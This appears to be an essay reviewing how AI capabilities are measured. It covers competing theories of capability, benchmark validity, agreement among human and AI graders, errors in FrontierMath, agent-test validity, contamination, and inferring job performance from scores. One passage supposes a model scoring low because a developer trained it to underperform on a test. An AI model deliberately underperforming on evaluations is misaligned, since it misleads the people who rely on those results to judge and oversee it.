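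Other theories replace the single ability with a list of skills that a model either has or lacks. The sum 3 + 4 − 1, for example, requires addition and subtraction. Suppose a model has learned only addition, that models with the necessary skills answer correctly 90% of the time, and that models without them guess correctly 20% of the time. If a question requires both skills, as this one does, the model has a 20% chance of answering correctly. If either skill is enough, because there is more than one way to reach the answer, it has a 90% chance. A researcher who makes the wrong assumption about how the skills combine will misjudge which ones the model has.

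All these theories come from testing people and treat mistakes as more or less random, but Jo and Wilson point out that AI models' mistakes often are not. A model may do consistently worse when someone rewords a question or changes the format of the answers. If it loses ten points whenever it has to answer with a letter, another thousand questions in that format won't reveal the loss. They suggest treating capability as performance averaged over all the natural ways of asking a question, but benchmarks usually contain only one wording of each question. Jo and Wilson ask researchers to state which theory they are using, and don't claim that any one theory is correct.

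Perrier (2025), in *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence*, goes further towards operationalism, arguing that what counts as AI capability depends on the measuring operations and scales we choose. The numbers do depend on these choices, and so do the differences we notice between models. But Perrier also wants a common framework so that researchers can compare results from different methods, which they could not do if each method defined its own capability.

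The philosophers Jacqueline Harding and Nathaniel Sharadin have proposed that a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed at the task when it tried. This fits how we talk about people. We say a sleeping pianist can play the piano because she would succeed if she woke up and tried. The proposal also explains how a model with a capability can still get a low score, for instance because a developer trained it to do badly on the test.

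The hard part is deciding what counts as trying for a model. Sol's score on the public ARC games nearly tripled when OpenAI changed the harness. The model was the same, so it seems natural to say that it could already play that well and that the official harness lowered its score. If OpenAI had instead trained Sol on thousands of similar games, we would be more inclined to say that it had acquired a new capability. Giving the model a few worked examples or a little extra training falls between these cases, and the proposal gives no obvious way to classify it.

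This account doesn't settle how many capabilities there are. "Sol would solve this puzzle if it tried" and "Sol would win this game if it tried" could both be true because of one thing inside the model or two unrelated things. To tell which, a realist needs evidence about what makes them true.

### What would settle it

Researchers could start by publishing each model's answer to each question. Two models may both score 50% on a mathematics benchmark even though one solves all the algebra problems and the other all the geometry problems. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) describes a collection of more than 10.7 million answers from 444 models to over 160,000 questions. With such data, researchers can test whether a benchmark measures a single capability before they compare it with others. The number of models per dataset ranges from 11 to 252, so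 the evidence linking some benchmarks will still be weak.

Researchers would then need models that differ in only one respect at a time. A laboratory could train one set of models of different sizes on identical data, and another set of the same size on different data. If scores on different benchmarks stopped rising together once size, date and training data were the same, the general factor would be a product of those three things. If models alike in all three still differed in their scores, and the better models scored higher on nearly every benchmark, a general ability would be a much more plausible explanation.

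Experiments on a single model could show whether two benchmarks depend on the same thing inside it. Unlike a child, a model can be copied exactly, so researchers could train one copy on grid puzzles, give another the same amount of unrelated training, and test both on the ARC games. They could also switch off the parts of the network that the model uses for the puzzles, if they can find them, and see whether it gets worse at the games while its knowledge of history stays the same. If both interventions affected the puzzles and the games together in many different models, researchers could reasonably say that the two tests measure a shared capability. If each intervention affected only the puzzles, the operationalist's two concepts would describe the models better.

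## Whether a benchmark score is evidence about anything outside the benchmark

If "mathematical ability" means a score on a particular benchmark, running the benchmark correctly is enough to measure it. But an engineering firm that buys a model to check calculations cares about calculations that aren't in the benchmark. The firm uses the score to predict how the model will do on those, so it needs evidence that the score predicts this reliably.

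### What benchmark makers check

Bean and colleagues found that this evidence is often missing. They started with 46,114 papers from six leading AI conferences and cut these to 2,189 with a keyword search. They then used GPT-4o mini to screen out irrelevant papers, which left 522. The 29 reviewers kept 445 of these.

Of these papers, 78.2% defined what they set out to measure, but only 53.4% offered evidence that the benchmark measured it. That evidence could be as little as the authors' suggestion that their design captured what users want. About 31% compared their results with a more realistic setting, and fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks.

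Just 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Suppose one model gets 82 of 100 questions right and another gets 78. If their mistakes are unrelated, the standard error of the difference, which is roughly how far chance alone would move it, is

√(0.82 × 0.18/100 + 0.78 × 0.22/100) ≈ 0.056

or 5.6 points. The first model's lead of 4 points could easily be luck. It is weak evidence about the next 100 questions of the same kind, and weaker still about engineering.

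The review also depends on judgement. Two reviewers independently read each of 46 papers, and their average kappa, a measure of agreement, was 0.524. Kappa is 1 when raters always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as expected by chance. On a question with three equally common answers, a kappa of 0.524 would mean the reviewers agreed about 68% of the time.

Some of the review's percentages are probably more trustworthy than others. In *Measurement Without Validity*, Caban (2026) surveyed 55 papers about testing AI agents and had three AI models repeat his classification. The four raters agreed well about which measure of agreement each paper reported, but much less about whether it was the right one. Similarly, reviewers can see whether a paper contains a statistical test, so the 16.0% figure should be fairly secure, but the 47.8% figure depends on what each reviewer considers contested.

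### Checking the grader

About 17% of the benchmarks in the review used an AI model to mark at least some answers. Researchers usually check the model's marks against people's marks, but those need checking too, which starts the validation regress.

In *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* (2026), four people labelled 168 images that an AI judge had scored. The judge's kappa with each person was between 0.53 and 0.58, and the average between two people was 0.53. The paper concludes that replacing the judge with a fifth person would not make the measurement more reliable. That seems right, but it is reassuring only if people are good at the task. An AI judge can also agree with people much less than people agree with each other. In a study that Caban cites, two people reached a kappa of 0.835 with each other, while the best AI judge reached 0.567 with people and a program that looked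 for matching text reached 0.049.

According to *Scalable Conversational Assessment* (2026), 28 graders in computing education showed almost no agreement even though they shared a rubric, a written list of what earns marks. They were also inconsistent when they marked the same work again. If a rubric gives marks for a "clear" explanation, for instance, each grader still has to decide what is clear.

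Experts can't always agree on what a rubric should reward. Caban cites a study in which three certified psychiatrists rated AI responses about mental health. Their agreement was between 0.09 and 0.30 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and on another measure they agreed less than they would have by chance. He concludes that "a good response" needs a better definition before anyone can measure it reliably. But the psychiatrists may have had different views of good care, in which case a more precise rubric would just favour one of those views.

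Mathematics benchmarks can contain serious errors, even though mathematics seems to offer a firmer stopping point because an answer is right or wrong whatever the graders think. FrontierMath is a set of several hundred very hard problems that Epoch AI commissioned from mathematicians. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of them. The following month, Epoch released a new version that addressed errors in 42% of the problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*.

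Mathematicians wrote the answers used to mark AI models, AI models found possible mistakes in those answers, and mathematicians decided which were real. This is a circle of the kind Chang described, and it improved the benchmark. But it can't remove every error, because if the models that screened the problems made the same mistake as the answer key, there would have been no disagreement to flag.

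A program that checks a formal proof line by line comes closer to ending the chain. Someone still has to confirm that the formal statement expresses the original problem, but this is much easier than checking a long proof. Other automatic graders look as secure but are not. Caban's example is a program that marks an answer about the capital of France as correct if it contains the word "Paris". It would accept "Paris is not the capital; Madrid is", which is a fault only because "correct" means something other than "accepted by this program". Since the program would accept that answer every time, no measure of agreement would reveal the fault.

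### When errors compound

AI agents are systems that carry out tasks in many steps, and testing them creates more places for error. A test of a customer service agent needs tasks, a simulated customer and a grader. Caban proposes that the validity of the whole test is at most the product of the validity of its parts:

V ≤ V₁ × V₂ × V₃

Here V₁ is how well the tasks represent the ability, V₂ is how well the simulated customers match real ones, and V₃ is how well the grader agrees with an independent standard. If these are 0.70, 0.80 and 0.75, V is at most 0.42, so the test would capture less than half of what we wanted to measure even though each part looks acceptable.

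Caban found evidence of problems with both tasks and simulated customers. On one set of airline booking tasks, an agent that did nothing passed 38%, so he puts V₁ at 0.62. Another study compared simulated customers with real people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Changing the AI model that played the customer moved the agents' success rates by up to 9 percentage points. The simulations also understated agents' performance on hard tasks and overstated it on moderately difficult ones. The mismatch was larger for speakers of African American Vernacular English (V₂ of about 0.80) than for speakers of Standard American English (about 0.88).

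Caban could not calculate V for any of the five benchmark set-ups he examined. Four of them use a fixed rule as the grader, so there is no second rater to compare it with. The fifth uses an AI grader, but there is no published comparison between that grader and people.

Caban presents the formula as a heuristic, not a theorem, and this caution is justified because the three numbers are not shares of the same thing. If every agent passes the 38% of tasks that require no action, their scores overstate how often they succeed, but the remaining tasks can still rank them correctly. The formula gives the same V whether the scores are used as evidence of how often an agent succeeds or of which agent is better. Caban's more general point, that a careful check of the grader can't make up for unrepresentative tasks, still holds because the grader only scores answers to the tasks it is given.

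### Nearly identical questions

Even with sound grading, success on one question may not carry over to another. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 136 families of four easy questions, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture aren't steaming. The questions in a family differ only in details like names, wording or layout. The researchers kept a question only if at least one AI model got it wrong, and a family only if at least three of four people solved its original question.

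Eighteen models answered every question six times. The researchers used the results to calculate each model's chance of being right on a single try and its chance of answering all four questions in a family correctly four times each, for 16 right answers. The five best models scored 96% to 98% on single tries but averaged 85.8% when all 16 answers had to be right. The table gives some examples as percentages.

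| Model | Single try | All 16 right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8 | 92.4 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8 | 85.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4 | 73.7 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2 | 63.0 |

Part of this drop is arithmetic. If GPT-6.2 Astra made random mistakes on 2.2% of its tries, it would get 16 in a row right only 0.978¹⁶ ≈ 70% of the time. It did much better than that because, on nearly every question, it was either right every time or wrong every time. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model always failed, and half from questions it sometimes failed.

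A model that can't count objects should fail all the counting questions in a family. But among the 12 best models, failing one question only weakly predicted failing the others. When a model failed any of the four questions in a family, it usually failed just one. In one family of spatial problems, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version, although the researchers had checked that it was unambiguous and followed the same logic as the others. A wrong answer to one question is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks the ability the question was meant to test.

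These results don't show that people are more consistent than AI models. People were right 90.8% of the time on the original questions in the final set, below the best models' scores. Nobody asked one person to answer 16 times, but someone who made random mistakes at that rate would get all 16 right only about 21% of the time. The researchers also chose questions that models had failed, so 85.8% doesn't estimate how reliable the models are on easy questions in general.

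The kinds of question that people did worst on tended to be the ones that models did best on. People had the most trouble with logical deduction, which the models almost always got right, while the models had trouble counting objects and reading text in pictures. An examiner can usually assume, from experience with people, that a student who solves difficult logic problems can also count objects, but that assumption fails for these models.

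The grading also relied on AI models. Gemini 3.1 Pro marked the answers, and Claude Fable 5.2, one of the models in the test, reviewed a sample of those marked wrong. It judged that only about 3% of them might be correct. This suggests that Gemini was not too strict, but reviewing only answers marked wrong can't detect wrong answers that Gemini accepted.

### FrontierMath's hardest problems

Epoch AI added a fourth tier to FrontierMath in July 2025. Professors and postdoctoral researchers wrote most of its 50 problems, often by condensing several weeks of research into a question whose answer a program can check. The best score at launch was about 5%, and Epoch wrote that AI might not solve some of the problems for decades. In September 2026, the Chinese outlet 量子位 reported that GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on the corrected version (*AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4*, 2026).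 Astra also solved the only problem that no AI had yet solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated.

Jay Pantone, who wrote that problem, said that earlier models had looked for numerical shortcuts, while Astra's solution was quite close to his own. The scoring program gives a shortcut and a full solution the same credit if both produce the right number, but the difference would matter to a mathematician who wants to know whether a model could help with a proof.

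Epoch's next benchmark tests something closer to research. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom selected 68 unsolved problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. A model has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, with a budget of $300 per problem. Astra solved two (3%), and the four other models solved none.

Astra's ability may still have carried over. A single ability can produce 97.6% on one test and 3% on another if the second is much harder, and the second test here consists of problems that mathematicians have been unable to solve. AI models had also already settled some well-known open questions, such as the unit distance conjecture, which an OpenAI model disproved in May 2026. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that such successes are hard to compare because companies don't usually disclose how many problems their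 models attempted. Adamczewski and Bloom's own benchmark fixes the problems and the budget in advance.

Astra's gains in mathematics did not fully extend to other kinds of work. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 83.0% on Tier 4, so Astra led by almost 15 points. Yet Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gave both models 61 on an index that combines many tests. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that Astra set a record of 170 on the mathematics version of Epoch's capabilities index, but scored 164 on the software version, behind Claude Fable 5.1 at 167. Someone who chose a programming model by Tier 4 scores might have chosen the wrong one.

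### Training for the test

A score can also rise because developers have prepared a model for a particular benchmark. The crudest form of this is contamination, when test questions or answers end up in the training data. Bean and colleagues report that models did significantly worse on new questions written to resemble GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, than on GSM8K itself. If the new questions were equally hard, some of the original score came from memory.

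Preparation can have the same effect without any leak. Developers who keep the methods that raise a benchmark score will gradually end up with methods that suit that benchmark. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) cites concerns that developers tailor their training to SWE-Bench, a popular test of fixing software, by using examples that closely resemble its tasks. It also quotes Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, as saying that the company's results for its Llama 4 models were "fudged a little bit". Meta's team had used different models for different benchmarks, so no single model had all the abilities the scores together suggested.

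Branford and Kraft's most serious example is FrontierMath. OpenAI paid for the benchmark, but neither OpenAI nor Epoch AI disclosed this until OpenAI had announced impressive results on it for its o3 model in December 2024. OpenAI had made only a verbal promise not to train on the problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that OpenAI has 28 of the 48 original private problems in that tier, with solutions, and that Epoch does not share the other 20.

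Branford and Kraft argue that such arrangements invalidate the idea of evaluation. This is a fair objection to relying on OpenAI's word, but the held-out problems allow a check that doesn't rely on it. A company that had trained on the shared problems should do much better on those than on the rest. By September 2026, AI models had solved every remaining problem in the tier at least once, including the held-out ones. Access to the answers therefore can't explain the whole rise from 5%, though it could still have affected earlier scores or comparisons between companies.

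Total scores rarely allow this kind of check. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* compares older models on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, with newer models on MMLU-Pro, a successor meant to be harder. The newer models still scored clearly higher, but the totals alone don't show how much of the difference comes from greater ability and how much from contamination. Results for each question would let researchers compare old questions with new ones, or public questions with private ones.

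### From a benchmark to a job

Buyers want to know how a product will do in their own work, but the evidence often comes in pieces. A developer reports a benchmark score, another study tests how well people catch the product's mistakes, and someone combines the two. Reynolds (2026) argues in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* that each piece can be sound while the combined conclusion is unsupported.

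In one of his examples, an AI model answers 90% of legal questions correctly when it receives the relevant documents. In a separate study, lawyers catch 99% of the invented citations in memos from a product that searches for documents itself. Multiplying these figures to predict that about 89% of the final memos will be sound would be a mistake, because neither result measures how well the product searches. The benchmark supplied the documents, and the lawyers checked only the citations that were in the memos. If the product fails to find an important case in 20% of searches, a fifth of the final memos will be seriously wrong, even though both original results were correct.

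Companies advertised legal research tools as free of hallucinations (made-up statements) because the tools searched a trusted database. Reynolds cites a later evaluation by Magesh and colleagues, which found that tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters each hallucinated on more than 17% of queries. The Thomson Reuters tool also gave incomplete answers to more than 60%. The companies had inferred, without testing, that searching a good database would produce good answers.

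An AI system with a higher benchmark score can make fewer errors than another system and still produce worse work after review. Suppose two systems each write 100 memos on the same requests. System A, which has the higher score, makes 10 errors, and system B makes 40. Reviewers catch all 40 of B's errors, which are invented citations and easy to catch, but only 5 of A's, which are mostly missing cases and hard to notice. A's final memos therefore contain five errors and B's contain none, although we might have expected one and four from the reviewers' overall catch rate of 90%.

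For a memo with at most one error, the correct calculation for each system is

P(final error) = P(draft error) × P(reviewers miss it, given a draft error by that system)

The last term has to be specific to the system. An average across systems works only if reviewers are equally good at catching each system's errors, and neither the benchmark nor the average catch rate can show that they are.

Reynolds connects these cases to a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Call something "grue" if it is green and was first examined before a certain date, or if it is blue and was not examined before then. Every emerald examined before that date is both green and grue, so the observations fit "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, even though the two claims imply different colors for emeralds not yet examined by that date. In the same way, a set of correct answers may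 fit both "this model is good at legal reasoning" and "this model is good at legal questions when someone supplies the documents". A few questions without documents can distinguish these descriptions, while more questions with documents can't. Reynolds calls an inference from observed cases to new ones projectible when there is good reason to make it. A benchmark can therefore support some inferences about new cases but not others.

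He accepts that existing theories of validity already require support for every step in an argument, and adds a procedure for finding the gaps. An evaluator writes down which system each study tested, on which cases, under what conditions, with what outcome and over what period, then checks whether the end of one study matches the beginning of the next.

A law firm could also skip most of the chain by testing the product on its own work. In Reynolds's invented example, a firm tries one product on 200 requests of each of two kinds and will accept serious errors in at most 3% of reviewed memos. On requests about whether a termination clause is enforceable, 38 drafts contain serious errors, but only one error remains after review. The firm can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 2.35%, so the product passes. On requests about how much notice an employee should get, 18 errors remain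 after review, so the product fails. The firm now has good evidence for a decision, but it hasn't settled whether the underlying model is good at legal reasoning. It also hasn't learned whether the benchmark predicts such errors, because it tested only one product.

### Prediction without a definition

The firm could find out whether the benchmark predicts errors by testing many products on the same requests. If it tested 30 and those with higher benchmark scores consistently left fewer errors, it could use the benchmark to choose which new products to try, even if nobody could define legal reasoning. As Reynolds acknowledges, a score can predict a particular outcome without measuring any single ability. This is a strong defence of benchmarks against the complaint that their makers can't agree on definitions.

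The history of AI gives some support to the view that benchmark scores are evidence about something outside the benchmark. In *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, Nguyen (2026) observes that researchers never agreed on what intelligence is and made progress mainly by trying things and keeping what performed well. But Nguyen warns that without a clear idea of intelligence, evaluations may become too fragmented for their results to be combined. This progress shows that benchmarks help developers build better models, which is a lower standard than predicting how a model will do in a particular job.

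This kind of validation requires a measurable outcome. In Reynolds's example, two lawyers list the legal authorities that each memo should contain before they see the product's memos, and record where they disagree. Their list could be wrong, so the validation regress remains, but the check is now closer to something the firm cares about for its own sake, whether its clients get bad advice.

Testing whether benchmark scores correlate with error rates also requires enough different systems. Four hundred requests to one product give only one pair of numbers, its benchmark score and its error rate, and one pair is not enough to calculate a correlation. Thirty products built on the same underlying model would be little better.

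Tests can agree with each other and still fail to predict the outcome of interest, so the outcome has to be checked directly. Reynolds describes a study by Jung and colleagues, who gave language models questionnaires designed to measure attitudes in people. The scores were related as psychologists would expect, so that models scoring higher for sexism, for instance, also tended to score higher for racism. By the usual standards, this is convergent evidence that the questionnaires work. But ranking the models by score did not give the same order as ranking them by their behaviour on matching practical tasks. For sexism and racism, models with higher scores tended to show less of that bias in the tasks.

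Predictions that have worked may also fail when the models change. Reynolds cites a preliminary analysis of four benchmarks in which one factor accounted for 92% of the variation in scores in 2023 and 2024. Its share fell to 64% after the arrival of models that reason at length before answering. A benchmark that had predicted scores on the other three well among the older models would then have predicted them less accurately.

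The firm could better anticipate such a failure if it knew why the benchmark predicted errors. Perhaps the products with high scores left fewer errors because their makers had also given them better search tools. A new product with an excellent score but a poor search tool would then leave more errors than its score predicted. The firm could discover this by using the product and counting the missing cases, but someone who understood the role of the search tools would know to test them first.
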